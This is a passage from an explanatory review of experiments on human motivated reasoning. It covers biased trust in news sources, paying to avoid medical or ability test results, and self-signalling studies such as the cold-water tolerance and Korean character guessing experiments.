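| Politics, study of pleasant facts | 5.3 points | 0.8 |
| Own performance, study of pleasant facts | 8.5 points | 2.7 |

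The estimate for pleasant facts is precise enough to rule out an effect much above one point. Optimists and pessimists also don't seem to be cancelling each other out in the average. On the non-political questions, people whose first guesses were optimistic trusted good news no more than those whose first guesses were pessimistic did.

This result counts somewhat against theories in which people believe things because they are pleasant. In a separate survey, most respondents expected the good news to make people happier, but they did not expect it to bias people's judgment. Still, someone can be glad that more children survive leukaemia but think about it only for a moment. The result might be different for parents of a child with the disease. In the electric shock experiments, where beliefs did move towards the pleasant answer, the participants themselves were about to receive or avoid the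 shocks.

Participants also estimated how many of 100 other people they had outscored on the earlier questions. *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2021) found that men trusted the news more when it said they had done better than they thought, while women trusted good and bad news equally (p = 0.001 for the difference). Men's first guesses were also too high on average, while women's were about right. Men and women showed similar bias on the political questions, so men are probably not more susceptible to motivated reasoning in general. Thaler attributes the difference to men's stronger wish to have outperformed others. But there was only one question about performance, and it concerned a quiz on politics and American facts. Men may care more about doing well on that quiz than on a different test.

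### How an honest person could show the same gap

The proof assumes that the number given in the first step is the person's median. Suppose a Republican gives a number for the murder rate that she privately thinks has a 54.5% chance of being too low. True News is then more likely than Fake News to tell her that the answer is greater. By Bayes' rule, she should put the chance that the source is True News at 54.5% after "greater" and 45.5% after "less". An error this small produces the full 9-point gap without any motive, provided that supporters of both parties err in the direction opposite to the answer that suits their own side.

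Thaler considers several reasons why people might make such a slip. One is that they may not know what a median is and give their mean instead, which is a different number if their beliefs are skewed. Participants had also stated a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. In about a third of cases, the number they gave as their median was exactly in the middle of this range, so skew was unlikely. Skew would have made the gap smaller in those cases, but it was larger, at 9.9 points compared with 8.3 in the others, although the difference is not significant.

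People could also have misstated the median on purpose to earn more. Someone who thinks the answer lies anywhere between 0 and 20 expects 95 points out of 100 for guessing 10, and then 75 points for a 50:50 judgment of the source. If she guesses 20, she expects only 90 points for the guess, but she will know that a "greater" message is a lie and a "less" message is true, so she gets the full 100 for judging the source. In the first round, participants didn't yet know that they would have to judge a source. They scored about the same on both tasks in that round as in later ones, so few of them can have used this trick.

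A third possibility is that people think again when they see the message, and their second thoughts favour their party. They spent about as long on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds), so they don't seem to have given either kind more thought, but their thoughts could still have favoured their party.

The remaining possibility is that people moderate their answers. A Republican may suspect that crime rose sharply but write down a cautious number closer to what other people would say. Thaler replies that this habit would also produce biased trust on the neutral questions, where none appeared. But people may be cautious only about politics, where they know that others disagree, and a question about latitude can't rule that out. Asking people, before they see any message, how likely the answer is to be above their number would test this more directly. Exaggeration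 would instead hide a motive, because a Republican who exaggerated the murder rate would have good reason to believe that the answer was lower. Some partisans evidently do exaggerate when little money is at stake, since paying them for accuracy makes their answers less partisan.

Participants may also have misunderstood the sources. If they thought that Fake News sent messages at random, instead of always lying, the proof would still hold, because a random source is equally likely to say "greater" or "less". It would be more serious if they thought that Fake News was biased against their own party, which is close to what many Americans meant by the phrase in 2018. If a participant thinks that Fake News sends unwelcome messages 60% of the time and True News sends them 50% of the time, Bayes' rule gives a 45% probability that the source is True News after an unwelcome message and 56% after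 a welcome one.

Thaler tested this with the half of participants who could revise their number after judging the source. People with this misreading would consider a welcome message informative even if Fake News had sent it, so they should follow welcome messages more than unwelcome ones that they trust equally. Thaler found no significant difference, but accepts that the data can't rule out a few such people. It is also hard to explain the gap for messages about one's own performance with this misreading, because those messages don't involve a political party.

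The same revisions help to show that people meant what they said about the sources. Participants were more likely to move their number in the direction of a welcome message than an unwelcome one. Someone who only wanted to show support for her party could have given a number that favored it at the start, and would have had no reason to move it further. In the replication, however, this difference was smaller and just short of significance (p = 0.055).

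### Judging other things about a source

Two other experiments let people protect a good opinion of themselves by misjudging where news came from. In *Motivated Mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2022) tested whether people treat repeated praise as independent confirmation. Participants took a short IQ test, and a computer generated two separate reports on whether they had scored in the top half, each with a two-in-three chance of being correct. Two characters, Ann and Bob, then passed on reports to the participants. Ann gave the first report, and Bob was equally likely to repeat it or to give the second. When Ann and Bob gave the same result, participants stated the probability that Bob had given the second report.

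Two identical results are more likely if Bob is repeating Ann. If μ is the probability that a participant gave to being in the top half beforehand, the Bayesian answer after two good results is

(3μ + 1) / (6μ + 4)

and after two bad results it is the same formula with 1 − μ in place of μ. A person who starts at 50% should answer 36% in both cases. But a person who starts at 80% should answer 39% after good results and 31% after bad ones, because praise from an independent report is what she would expect. Unlike Thaler's messages, these results do carry information about their source, so an honest person can trust good news more.

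After adjusting for the Bayesian answer and test performance, Bolte and Fan found that people thought Bob's result was about 4 points more likely to be new when both results were good (p = 0.036). In a control version, 454 people judged identical reports about a ball drawn from a container, with the same starting probabilities they had given for their own success. The asymmetry disappeared, and the two versions differed significantly. This comparison is stronger evidence than the adjusted result because participants' answers followed the Bayesian benchmark only weakly.

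The effect did not show up when people simply guessed whether Bob was repeating Ann. It also didn't make their final beliefs about their own score measurably more optimistic, as they gave good results a weight of 0.64 and bad results a weight of 0.62. Bolte and Fan calculate that even a 5-point bias about Bob would change the weight on good results by at most 0.03, so the experiment was too small to detect such a change. The bias was significant among women but not among men, the reverse of Thaler's result. Because the difference between the sexes also depended on the method of analysis, neither pattern looks safe to generalise.

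In *Attribution Errors*, an unpublished manuscript, Avtar and Ballyk (2026) gave people a message about themselves and asked which of two sources, one more informative than the other, had sent it. According to Qiao, these judgments shifted in the flattering direction, especially when knowing the source mattered more for working out the truth. If people make bigger errors when the source matters more, they may be misjudging it to protect their opinion of themselves.

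Here too, an honest person may distrust bad news. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 70% chance of having done well, and she gets a message that is equally likely to come from a source that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a good message has a 55% chance of having come from the better source, but a bad one has only a 43% chance. The two figures are equal only if she starts at 50%. Thaler's use of the median puts everybody at 50%, whatever they believe about the question.

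### Different priors and different trust

This matters for a long dispute about politics. Many studies show supporters of two parties the same evidence and find that each side finds it more convincing when it favours their own position. In 2020, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued that such designs often can't show that political motives cause this, because the two sides also start with different beliefs.

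Those starting beliefs can have a large effect. Suppose a news outlet is equally likely to be one that always tells the truth or one that publishes claims at random, and it reports that a policy reduced crime. A voter who gave that claim an 80% chance of being true should now give the outlet a 62% chance of being truthful, while a voter who gave it a 20% chance should give the outlet 29%. Their answers would differ by 33 points even if neither voter had any wishes about crime or made any mistakes.

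Thaler accepts that honest errors and differences may outweigh motives in studies where the news is informative. He replies that a motive can still be detected when the message is tailored to each person's own median, which gives neither side a reason to trust it more. This answers the claim that the evidence for political motives reflects only different priors. It doesn't settle how much everyday disagreement comes from motives, because real news is rarely tailored this way.

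Participants' scores suggest that other errors were larger. They averaged about 66 points out of 100 for judging sources, while always answering 50% would have earned 75 on average. A motive that moved answers 4.5 percentage points in each direction would lower the score by only 0.2 points. Most of the loss therefore has other causes, such as people seeing meaning in a message that had none, although some may come from wishes that a person's party doesn't predict.

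However, priors may themselves result from earlier wishes. On political topics, participants trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News. To explain this, Thaler supposes that a person who wants crime to have fallen has already guessed too low, so the false message that the answer is even lower is also the one she would like to hear. It could also be an honest mistake, if the faulty argument behind her first guess comes back to mind and makes the false message seem plausible. The neutral questions showed no preference for Fake News, but they test this alternative only weakly, since few people have arguments about a random number. The study of pleasant facts is a better test because people do have arguments about poverty and infant mortality, yet their first guesses on non-political questions didn't predict which messages they trusted.

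Pennycook and Rand argued in 2019 that people fall for partisan fake news mainly because they don't think enough. *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this, since people with higher cognitive ability were generally better at telling true news from false, even when the truth contradicted their position. But on some topics, higher ability went with more motivated judgments, so more thinking doesn't reliably remove the bias.

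None of these political experiments assigned people to a party at random. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that a clean test has to change the motive itself, and that earlier attempts to do so also gave people political information. In his design, more than 2,000 Americans answer a survey and about a week later are told either that they did well or badly on it, or that their answers were similar to or different from other people's. This feedback, which is mostly invented, is meant to change how much they need to feel good about themselves or belong to a group. They then receive paid practice in learning facts about unemployment and the government deficit. But a person who hears that she did badly, or that most people disagreed with her, also has an honest reason to rely less on her earlier beliefs.

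## Offering people the chance to pay not to know

People who fear bad news can refuse to receive it. *Information avoidance* means declining free or useful information, or giving something up in order not to receive it.

### Why free information should be worth having

Free information can't have negative value for people who want only to hold accurate beliefs and make good choices. Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance that he has a disease. Treatment would be worth $1,000 to him if he is ill, and its side effects would be as bad for him as losing $300, whether or not he is ill. Without a test, treatment is worth 0.2 × $1,000 − $300 = −$100 to him, so he declines it. With a perfect test, he takes the treatment only if he is ill, which is worth 0.2 × ($1,000 − $300) = $140 on average. If the treatment didn't work, the test would be worth nothing to him, but it wouldn't harm him, since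 he could ignore the result.

Most refusals of information in everyday life are hard to interpret because getting it usually takes time or money. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, therefore count a refusal as active avoidance only if the person knows that the information is available and would refuse it even if it were free. An experimenter can check the second condition by charging people to avoid the information, since somebody who gives up $10 to avoid a test result isn't trying to save money.

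The price someone will pay not to know measures the harm of knowing minus the benefit. If the man would pay $10 to avoid a test that would otherwise be worth $140 to him, not knowing must be worth at least $150 to him. The method therefore understates how much people dread useful news, and it misses people who dread the result but take the test anyway.

### Herpes tests

In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) offered 194 students in California blood tests for two strains of the herpes virus. HSV-1 usually causes cold sores, and HSV-2 usually causes genital herpes. After reading about both, students made six choices. In one, they chose between receiving $11 and taking the HSV-2 test, or receiving $1 and not taking it.

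Students who refused the test still had to give blood, so fear of needles was no reason to refuse. The laboratory sent each student their results confidentially, and neither the researchers nor the student's doctor saw them. Anyone who tested positive could get free counselling.

Only about one student in ten would have to give blood, and only one of that student's six choices would count. Refusing a test therefore cost 17 cents on average. These low odds applied equally to the test and the payment, so they didn't change which option was better, but they gave students little reason to think hard about their answers.

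| Students | Gave up $10 to avoid HSV-1 test | Gave up $10 to avoid HSV-2 test |
|---|---|---|
| All 194 | 6.7% (13 people) | 11.9% (23 people) |
| The 96 who did the herpes part first | 5% (5 people) | 16% (15 people) |
| The 98 who did a task about prizes first | 8% (8 people) | 8% (8 people) |

Press accounts differ because they use different rows of this table. Connecticut Public's *Why We Think Ignorance Is Bliss, Even When It Hurts Our Health* (2014) reports that 5% refused the HSV-1 test and three times as many refused the HSV-2 test, while Claremont Graduate University's *CGU study finds that college students will pay to avoid STD testing* (2014) reports nearly 7% and nearly 12%. The paper's main analysis uses only the 96 students who did the herpes part first. The last row, calculated by subtraction, shows no difference between the two tests. The headline result, that students were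 three times as likely to avoid the test for HSV-2, the worse disease, is therefore based on 15 refusals against 5.

Another of the six choices, in which students had to take one of the two tests, gives better evidence that they were avoiding the worse news. Of the 21 students who had paid to avoid at least one test and had never paid to take one, 13 gave up $10 to take the HSV-1 test instead of the HSV-2 test, and only three did the opposite.

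Fewer students also gave up money to avoid a test than to take one. About 23% of all the students gave up $10 to take the HSV-1 test, and 25% did so for the HSV-2 test.

### Other reasons for refusing

Some students may have had no use for the result. The American Academy of Family Physicians, in *Screening for Genital Herpes Simplex Virus Infection in Asymptomatic Adults*, advises doctors not to screen people without symptoms, because only about half of positive results are correct. But a student who merely thought the result was useless would have no reason to give up $10 to avoid it. The student would need to expect some harm from it, such as a false alarm that upset a relationship.

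Fear of disclosure is harder to rule out. Ten students who had refused a test said afterwards that they didn't want to know whether they had herpes. Nine gave unnecessary stress as a reason, but five worried that other people would find out and three about insurers. Making the news worse doesn't separate dread from fear of disclosure, because a more frightening disease can also be more embarrassing. The students said genital herpes would put them off a potential partner more than oral herpes would.

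Another 15 of the students who had refused a test said they *would* like to know whether they had herpes. Some of them may have misread the choices, and others may have wanted the result at a better time or from their own doctor.

Some people also pay to postpone news they have no reason to dread. In the task about prizes, each student had two sealed envelopes, one with a 10% chance of containing $10 and the other with a 10% chance of containing $100. Students could open both at the end of the session, but 36% gave up 50 cents to avoid opening the $10 envelope early, and 25% did so for the $100 envelope. Perhaps they enjoyed the suspense. In a replication with 99 people, who could see the banknotes and rolled the dice themselves, the figures were 12% and 17%. Studies of avoidance therefore need a neutral comparison.

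Outside the laboratory, people may also fail to get information because they are busy or not paying attention. Golman and his co-authors describe a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Among those who had taken a test, 18% never went back for the result, but only 23% of those said they had been afraid of it. In *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*, Thornton offered people in rural Malawi randomly chosen payments for collecting their HIV results. Without a payment, 34% collected them, and even the smallest payment doubled that share. Many of those who stayed away without a payment therefore can't have strongly wanted not to know.

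*Information Avoidance and Medical Screening*, a field experiment in China, tested whether people would still refuse a medical test that was free and took no effort. The researchers first asked people how likely they thought they were to have a disease. They then offered a diabetes test at different prices to three randomly chosen groups, one of which could have it free, according to the experiment's registration (Meng and Song, 2018). They also offered a cancer test so they could compare the two diseases. Some people refused a test even when it was free and took no effort.

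As the price of the diabetes test rose, people at both low and high risk dropped out. The researchers explain this with models in which people care about what they expect to happen to them as well as what does happen. But someone who is almost sure that they do or don't have diabetes learns little from a test, and might decline to pay for one even if they wanted only accuracy. Refusals of the free test are better evidence of avoidance, but refusing cost people no money, so some may not have cared about the result.

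### Avoidance without a distorted belief

Paying to avoid a result suggests that a person wants to protect a belief or a mood, but it doesn't show that the belief is distorted. A woman who thinks she has a 10% chance of infection may be right and still not want to know.

Her reason can't simply be that infection would be bad news. A perfect test has a 90% chance of lowering her estimate from 10% to 0% and a 10% chance of raising it to 100%, so her estimate would still be 10% on average. If her distress rises in proportion to her estimate, the test doesn't change her average distress, and she has no reason to pay to avoid it.

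One way to explain her refusal is that bad news hurts her more than good news pleases her. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues object in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* that many such models unrealistically predict that someone who avoids information when expecting bad news will also avoid it when expecting good news. They propose instead that getting news makes people think more about the subject. An employee who suspects that her manager is unhappy with her can put it out of her mind until she reads the evaluation. In one of their five online experiments, people were keener to see their test results when they expected good news. On this account, people can avoid information even if all their beliefs follow Bayes' rule.

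The woman may also refuse because not knowing leaves her free to deceive herself. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey use this idea in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* to explain why few people take the genetic test for Huntington's disease. The disease is a fatal brain disorder that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and has no cure. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a blood test shows with certainty whether they have.

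In their model, which extends Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations*, untested people can convince themselves that they are healthy, but they must then live accordingly. For someone who would do this, the test is worth

p × (Ω − δ) − C

where p is the true risk, Ω is the loss from living as a healthy person when one is ill, δ is the weight the person gives to looking forward to a healthy future, and C is the cost of the test. If p is 0.5, Ω is 0.6 and δ is 0.4, the test is worth 0.1 before its cost. If δ is 0.7, it is worth −0.05, and the person would pay not to take it. When Ω is greater than δ, the test becomes more valuable as the risk rises, up to the point where the person would stop living as though healthy.

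The researchers followed 1,001 people at risk of the disease who had not taken the test when they joined the study. About 7% took it over the next ten years, and 5% did so before they had any symptoms. As the model predicts, people with stronger signs of the disease were more likely to take it.

Unlike Ganguly and Tasoff, Oster and her co-authors could compare people's beliefs with medical evidence. Untested people whom an examiner considered at least 99% certain to have the disease put their chance of carrying the gene at 52% on average, and 11% of them said there was no chance at all. Most of the untested also lived like people who knew they were healthy. For example, people who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they did not, but people who were unsure retired at the same rate as the known non-carriers.

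These people were clearly too optimistic, but their optimism could still be an honest mistake. The examiners did not tell them their findings, so some may not have noticed their own symptoms. The researchers tried to allow for this when calculating the true risks. But the illness can also damage people's awareness of their own symptoms. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, a later paper, takes up this explanation. Oster and colleagues reply that beliefs barely changed even among people with mild signs, who were unlikely to be confused, and that confusion would not consistently make people underestimate their risk. The second reply doesn't rule out impaired awareness, because people who can't perceive their symptoms will underestimate their risk.

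This study also set no price for not knowing the result. The laboratory charged about $200 to $300 for the test, and counselling could double the cost. Many people who took the test paid for it themselves, probably to keep the result from their insurer, so worries about privacy may have discouraged others from taking it.

### Avoiding feedback about ability

Eil and Rao's participants responded erratically to bad news about their intelligence and looks. Eil and Rao also asked them to put a price on learning their exact rank. People who had received unfavourable hints were less likely to want the full result, and some paid to avoid it. In a neutral task, people's interest in learning more did not depend on whether the hints were good or bad. A general love of suspense or dislike of feedback would have appeared in both tasks, so the avoidance was probably related to self-image.

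People who can't avoid feedback may still be able to choose a kind that is easy to dismiss. Castagnetti and Schmacker (2022) give the example of a student who must choose between two supervisors. Both praise good work, but when work is poor, one says so clearly and the other says nothing. A student who knows this can learn as much from the silence as from the criticism, but the silence is easier to dismiss.

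An earlier version of the paper, *Protecting the Ego* (Castagnetti and Schmacker 2020), describes the test. Participants took an IQ test and then judged whether they had scored in the top half of their session. A control group instead saw a random number and judged whether it was in the top half of a set of four. The computer then gave everyone three hints by drawing coloured balls from an urn, and they restated their belief after each hint. They could win £6 under the matching method.

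Before the first hint, some participants chose which pair of urns the hints would come from. In some pairs, a bad hint was a red ball with a written explanation. In others, it was an equally informative grey ball with no explanation. Other pairs differed in how reliable the hints were.

People who want to win the prize should choose the most reliable hints. For someone who starts at 50%, a hint that is right 80% of the time gives a 67% chance of winning on average, compared with 63% for a hint that is right 60% of the time. Choosing the weaker hint costs them 24 pence on average if that answer counts for payment. Participants judging their IQ were more likely than the control group to choose weaker hints, and to choose hints in which bad news was grey.

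People may have chosen the grey balls because they found them easier to ignore. To separate the effect of the balls from the effect of choosing them, the researchers assigned other participants to urns. People judging their IQ responded less to bad news than to good news, but only when the bad news was grey. People judging a random number responded to both, whatever the colour, so participants seem to have understood what a grey ball meant. By the end, those who received clear good and bad hints about their IQ were no longer overconfident on average, while those who received weaker hints with grey bad news still were.

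This is better evidence of motivated belief than a refusal alone, because the experiment measures what people believe after they receive the information. It also offers one reason studies of asymmetric updating disagree, which is that some hints are easier to misread than others.

Castagnetti and Schmacker found no sign that people protected their self-image by choosing feedback in which good news was more informative than bad news. *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, by contrast, reports that people will pay for such feedback. The information in that study couldn't help people make decisions, whereas Castagnetti and Schmacker paid participants for accurate beliefs.

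### Avoiding the other side's arguments

People may also avoid arguments against their moral or political views. Çıbık (2023), in *Avoiding Dissonant Information*, studied this with 1,000 Americans who either supported or opposed abortion rights. Participants read an article and earned 10 cents for each question they answered correctly about it. For the next round, Çıbık assigned everyone an article that opposed their view and gave them $1. They could offer part of this money to switch to an article that supported their view. The computer drew a number between 0 and 100 and made the switch if the offer in cents was at least that high.

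About 43% of participants offered money, and their average offer was 44 cents. Opponents of abortion rights offered about 10 cents more than supporters. Half of the participants had read an opposing article in the first round and half a supporting one, but which one they read made no difference to their offers.

These offers measure how strongly people preferred one article to another, so they are harder to interpret than payments to avoid a test result. Participants rated articles that opposed their view as less reliable, and someone who honestly expects an article to mislead them has a reason to avoid it even if it doesn't upset them. Others may have expected the questions about a supportive article to be easier. When Çıbık asked participants to explain their choice, those who paid used more negative and moral language, while those who didn't talked more about money. This fits the idea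 that people paid to avoid distress, but it doesn't show that their opinions about abortion were wrong or biased.

### Whether avoidance spreads

When people work in groups, one person's decision not to know can harm the others. For instance, the employees of a failing bank might each prefer not to look at the accounts, and the losses grow until somebody does. Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025) tested whether this harm makes avoidance contagious in *Heads in the Sand*.

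Each group of participants might have to listen to a series of distressing screams at the end of the session. Participants chose whether to find out immediately if they would, or to wait. Each person who chose to find out immediately made any screams quieter for the whole group, so choosing to wait meant risking louder screams. The researchers told some groups that 80% of an earlier group had chosen to wait, and told others that only 20% had.

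Participants in the groups that heard the higher figure expected 59% of their own group to wait, while those in the other groups expected 37%. They were also more likely to wait themselves (33% compared with 24%). Individual responses varied widely, however. When participants said what they would do for each possible number of people waiting, about 20% became more likely to wait as that number rose, and another 20% became less likely to. About 42% always wanted to find out immediately, and just under 9% always wanted to wait.

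To check whether participants were just copying what they thought was normal behaviour, the researchers asked them how they would feel if they found out immediately. Those who had heard the higher figure expected to feel worse after bad news, but not after good news. Expecting louder screams would explain this difference, while copying alone would not. Participants had good reason to expect louder screams if more people were going to wait, so avoidance could spread through the group without anyone holding a distorted belief.

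## Observing whether people act to produce good signs about themselves

People can protect a comforting belief by avoiding evidence, as when someone refuses a medical test, or by producing evidence in its favour. A man worried about his heart might run up the stairs and feel reassured when he reaches the top, although one flight does not make his heart any healthier. This is *self-signaling*, or choosing an action partly because of what it would show you about yourself. Experimenters can look for it in what people do, without relying on what they say they believe.

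### Cold water and healthy hearts

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in cold water until they couldn't bear it. The students then learned about a supposed inborn heart condition that shortens life. One group heard that people with healthy hearts tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and the other heard that they tolerate it for less time. Everyone then exercised and put their arm back in the water.

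In both groups, tolerance changed in the direction the students had been told was healthy. Stanford University News Service reports that most students shifted this way, and that most denied consciously trying to. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) reports that a significant minority later admitted trying to influence the test, and that these students were pessimistic about their hearts.

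Keeping an arm in cold water hurts, so the shift in how long people did it is harder to dismiss as boasting than a statement that their heart is fine, which takes no effort to make. Numbness, tiredness and practice can't explain the shift, because they would affect both groups alike.

However, the stories may have changed what students expected as well as what they wanted. Most students have good reason to think they are healthy. If such a student hears that healthy people tolerate the cold better after exercise, she may expect the second attempt to hurt less, which can make the pain easier to bear. She would then hold out longer even if she didn't care about the result. An experimenter could measure this effect by telling another group the same story about a trait nobody cares about, such as a common blood group. Expectation alone can't explain the students who admitted trying.

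Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment suggests another honest explanation. They had 315 undergraduates each read one of two theories about which voters determine an election's margin of victory. A single vote had the same effect under both theories, but only one let students imagine that their voting could induce like-minded people to vote too. More of the students who read that theory said they would vote. Some may have mistaken a sign for a cause. A student who made the same mistake about cold water might hold out longer because she thought doing so would help her heart.

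### How much comfort a good sign can give

In a model that Bodner and Prelec introduced in 1995, an action is worth its ordinary payoff plus the value of what it reveals to the person who takes it:

total value = ordinary payoff + λ × value of the resulting belief about oneself

For the students, the ordinary payoff was the discomfort of the water, and the resulting belief brought relief or anxiety about their hearts. The number λ is the weight a person gives to that feeling. The model divides a person into two parts. One chooses the action, and the other can't observe the reasons for it and has to infer them from the action, as a stranger would.

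How comforting the result is therefore depends on how much the second part discounts it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her heart is healthy. If nobody tried to influence the test, tolerance would rise in 80% of people with healthy hearts and 20% of people with unhealthy ones. But half of the people whose tolerance would not have risen push themselves until it does. She is one of those who push themselves, and her tolerance time rises.

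| What she takes into account | Her belief that her heart is healthy |
|---|---|
| Only that her time went up | 80% |
| That her time went up, and how often people push themselves | 60% |
| That she pushed herself | 20% |

Pushing herself comforts her most if she takes the longer time at face value, and not at all if she recognises what she did. If she knows how common pushing is but not whether she did it, she still gets some false comfort. But if everyone reasoned this way, people would not become too optimistic on average. Three-quarters would see their time rise and put their chances at 60%, while the rest would put theirs at 20%, so the average would stay at 50%. If everyone took their time at face value, the average would rise to 65%.

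People may continue to send themselves good signs even when they discount those signs completely. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a doctoral student who had little to show for about six years of work. She told a gathering of friends that she would finish her dissertation within the year, and when one of them said she never would, she threw a glass of sherry in his face. She may have believed what she said. Or she may have got no reassurance from it, and said it because admitting that she wouldn't finish would have been all too convincing. In that case, her statement was motivated but her private belief was accurate.

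### Guessing before seeing

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested the theory on 85 Princeton students who were unfamiliar with Korean writing. In the first phase, the students looked at 100 Korean characters, decided whether each looked more "male-like" or "female-like", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. An answer was correct if it matched the majority opinion of an earlier group, and each correct answer earned 2 cents.

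In the second phase, the students saw the same characters in a different order. Before each one appeared, they guessed whether it would be male or female, and once they saw it, they classified it again. Each correct guess and each correct classification earned 2 cents, but the students did not learn how they had done until the end.

Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character that looks female to her. If she classifies it as male, she can tell herself that she guessed correctly. Doing so will probably cost her 2 cents and doesn't make her guess correct, since the earlier group has already determined the answer.

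The researchers varied this temptation with a $40 bonus. In one condition, it went to the three students who classified most accurately, and in the other to the three who guessed most accurately. Let *a* be the value of a correct guess and *c* the value of a correct classification. A student who always confirms her guesses, and knows it, learns nothing by confirming one, so she still gives it a 50% chance of being right. If she contradicted it, that chance would fall to zero. Even if she is sure that the character is female, she will therefore call it male when

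λ × a / 2 > c

A bonus for guessing raises *a*, so it should make students confirm their guesses more often, while a bonus for classifying raises *c* and should make them do so less often.

Students sometimes changed their minds about a character for no particular reason, so the test is whether they did so more often when their guess contradicted their first classification than when the two agreed. The rates in the first two rows below follow from the published shares of each type of answer.

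| | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Changed classification when the guess contradicted it | 40% | 49% |
| Changed classification when the guess agreed with it | 22% | 16% |
| Students with a significant bias towards their guesses | 53% | 73% |

The first two rows differ by 18 percentage points with the bonus for classifying and by 33 with the bonus for guessing. As a share of all answers, changes that confirmed a guess exceeded changes that contradicted one by 6.6 points with the classifying bonus and 14.8 points with the guessing bonus.

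Engelmann and colleagues object that the bias could be confirmation bias, since someone who has just guessed "male" may look for male features even if nothing depends on the guess. They point out that the bias also appeared in the condition meant to weaken the motive. The objection is fair for the bias in general, though students in that condition still earned 2 cents for each correct guess, so they had some reason to want their guesses to be right. Confirmation bias doesn't explain why the gap was nearly twice as large when the bonus was for guessing.

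That difference has other possible explanations. Students may have paid more attention to their guesses when $40 depended on them, which could strengthen an honest confirmation bias. They also had less reason to classify carefully, since a correct classification was worth only 2 cents and repeating the guess saved effort. Confirmation bias can't explain the wishful thinking in Engelmann and colleagues' own experiments, where people had no guess to defend.

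### Whether belief follows the action

The confidence ratings give some indication of whether students believed their own classifications. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec divided the students by the strength of the statistical evidence of bias. The 20 with moderate bias confirmed their guesses 63% of the time, and their confidence rose when they did. The 30 with strong bias confirmed their guesses 76% of the time, but their confidence did not rise when they did. Confidence rose most among students who confirmed about 65% of their guesses.

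The researchers' explanation is that people don't become suspicious when they are right slightly more often than chance, but nobody can believe that they are guessing a random sequence correctly three times out of four. If so, students with strong bias would be like the doctoral student on the less flattering reading, who avoids admitting failure but isn't reassured.

Strongly biased students also confirmed their guesses unusually quickly. The researchers take this as a sign that these students were suppressing evidence instead of weighing it selectively, but people who had stopped trying and just repeated their guesses would also be quick and unconfident. In the first phase, before they knew about the bonus, the strongly biased students were the most accurate, at 66.2% compared with 61.5% for students without bias, so they did not start out careless. They may have lost interest in the second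 phase, when their accuracy fell to 62.8%.

Lost interest doesn't explain why moderately biased students became more confident, but honest confirmation bias could. Students also earned no money for their ratings, so they had little reason to think hard about them. The experiment gives good evidence that incentives changed how students classified the characters, but weaker evidence that students came to believe their classifications.

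A related dispute concerns the students in the cold-water experiment who denied trying to shift their tolerance. Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of them knew at some level what they were doing. The philosopher Alfred Mele replied that a wish for a healthy heart could make people both shift their tolerance and believe they hadn't, without any hidden knowledge of the truth. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec doubt this, because whatever produces the shift must register both a person's natural tolerance and the faked one. The denials may be motivated beliefs either way, since a false belief about one's own effort can be motivated with or without such hidden knowledge.

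### Pain, speed and vague feedback

In *Effort denial in self-deception*, Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014) ran a near-repeat of the cold-water test. They led women to think that their pain tolerance was a sign of how good their skin would be in future. The women changed their tolerance in the flattering direction, but their ratings of their own effort implied the opposite. The researchers propose that people attribute an action partly to their own choice and partly to something outside their control, and shift the balance to suit themselves.

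The ratings might also be honest if expectation affects pain. A woman who expects to tolerate more may find the pain easier to bear, and so hold out longer with less effort. That explanation works less well for a second experiment, which found the same pattern without any pain. In that experiment, people searched for hidden pictures, and performance was supposedly linked to self-control.

People should find it harder to misjudge their own effort when they can see exactly what they did. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested this in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. They told participants to go as fast as they could, and that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence. Participants deceived themselves only when the feedback on their performance was vague, not when it gave precise values.

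### Giving money away in private

Most economic research on self-signaling is about generosity. If people give partly to convince themselves they are kind, they should give more when the gift has a greater effect on how they see themselves. Van der Weele and von Siemens (2014), in *Bracelets of Pride and Guilt*, tested this by making a donation harder to forget. They fastened cloth bracelets to the wrists of 122 students in Frankfurt, who then divided €20 between themselves and the Red Cross. Some students knew the researchers would cut the bracelet off before they left. The others knew they would have to wear it for two weeks to earn another €10, which the first group could earn just by coming back.

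The bracelet worked as a reminder. Students who had to keep it expected to think about the experiment "often", while the others expected to think about it "from time to time". But the students who had to keep the bracelet gave slightly less, €6.86 on average compared with €7.09. The experiment was too small to rule out an increase in giving of up to about €2, and some students may have given less because they felt that wearing the bracelet was already a sacrifice. Still, the result is evidence against a strong effect. The published version, *Bracelets of Pride and Guilt* (2020), reports two experiments and finds no evidence of self-signaling in either.

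Other researchers varied the chance that a person's decision would take effect. If a €10 gift has only a one-in-ten chance of going through, it costs €1 on average but may still feel like a generous choice. Self-signaling therefore predicts larger gifts when the chance is low. Van der Weele and von Siemens report that Grossman found no such increase in 2009. But a low chance also lets people excuse a selfish choice by telling themselves it probably won't matter. If some people use a low chance to feel generous cheaply and others use it as an excuse, the average gift could stay the same even though both groups care about their self-image. Regner and Matthey's *Actions and the Self* compared these two motives by asking people how much they would return to somebody who had sent them money, and found that self-deception was prevalent.

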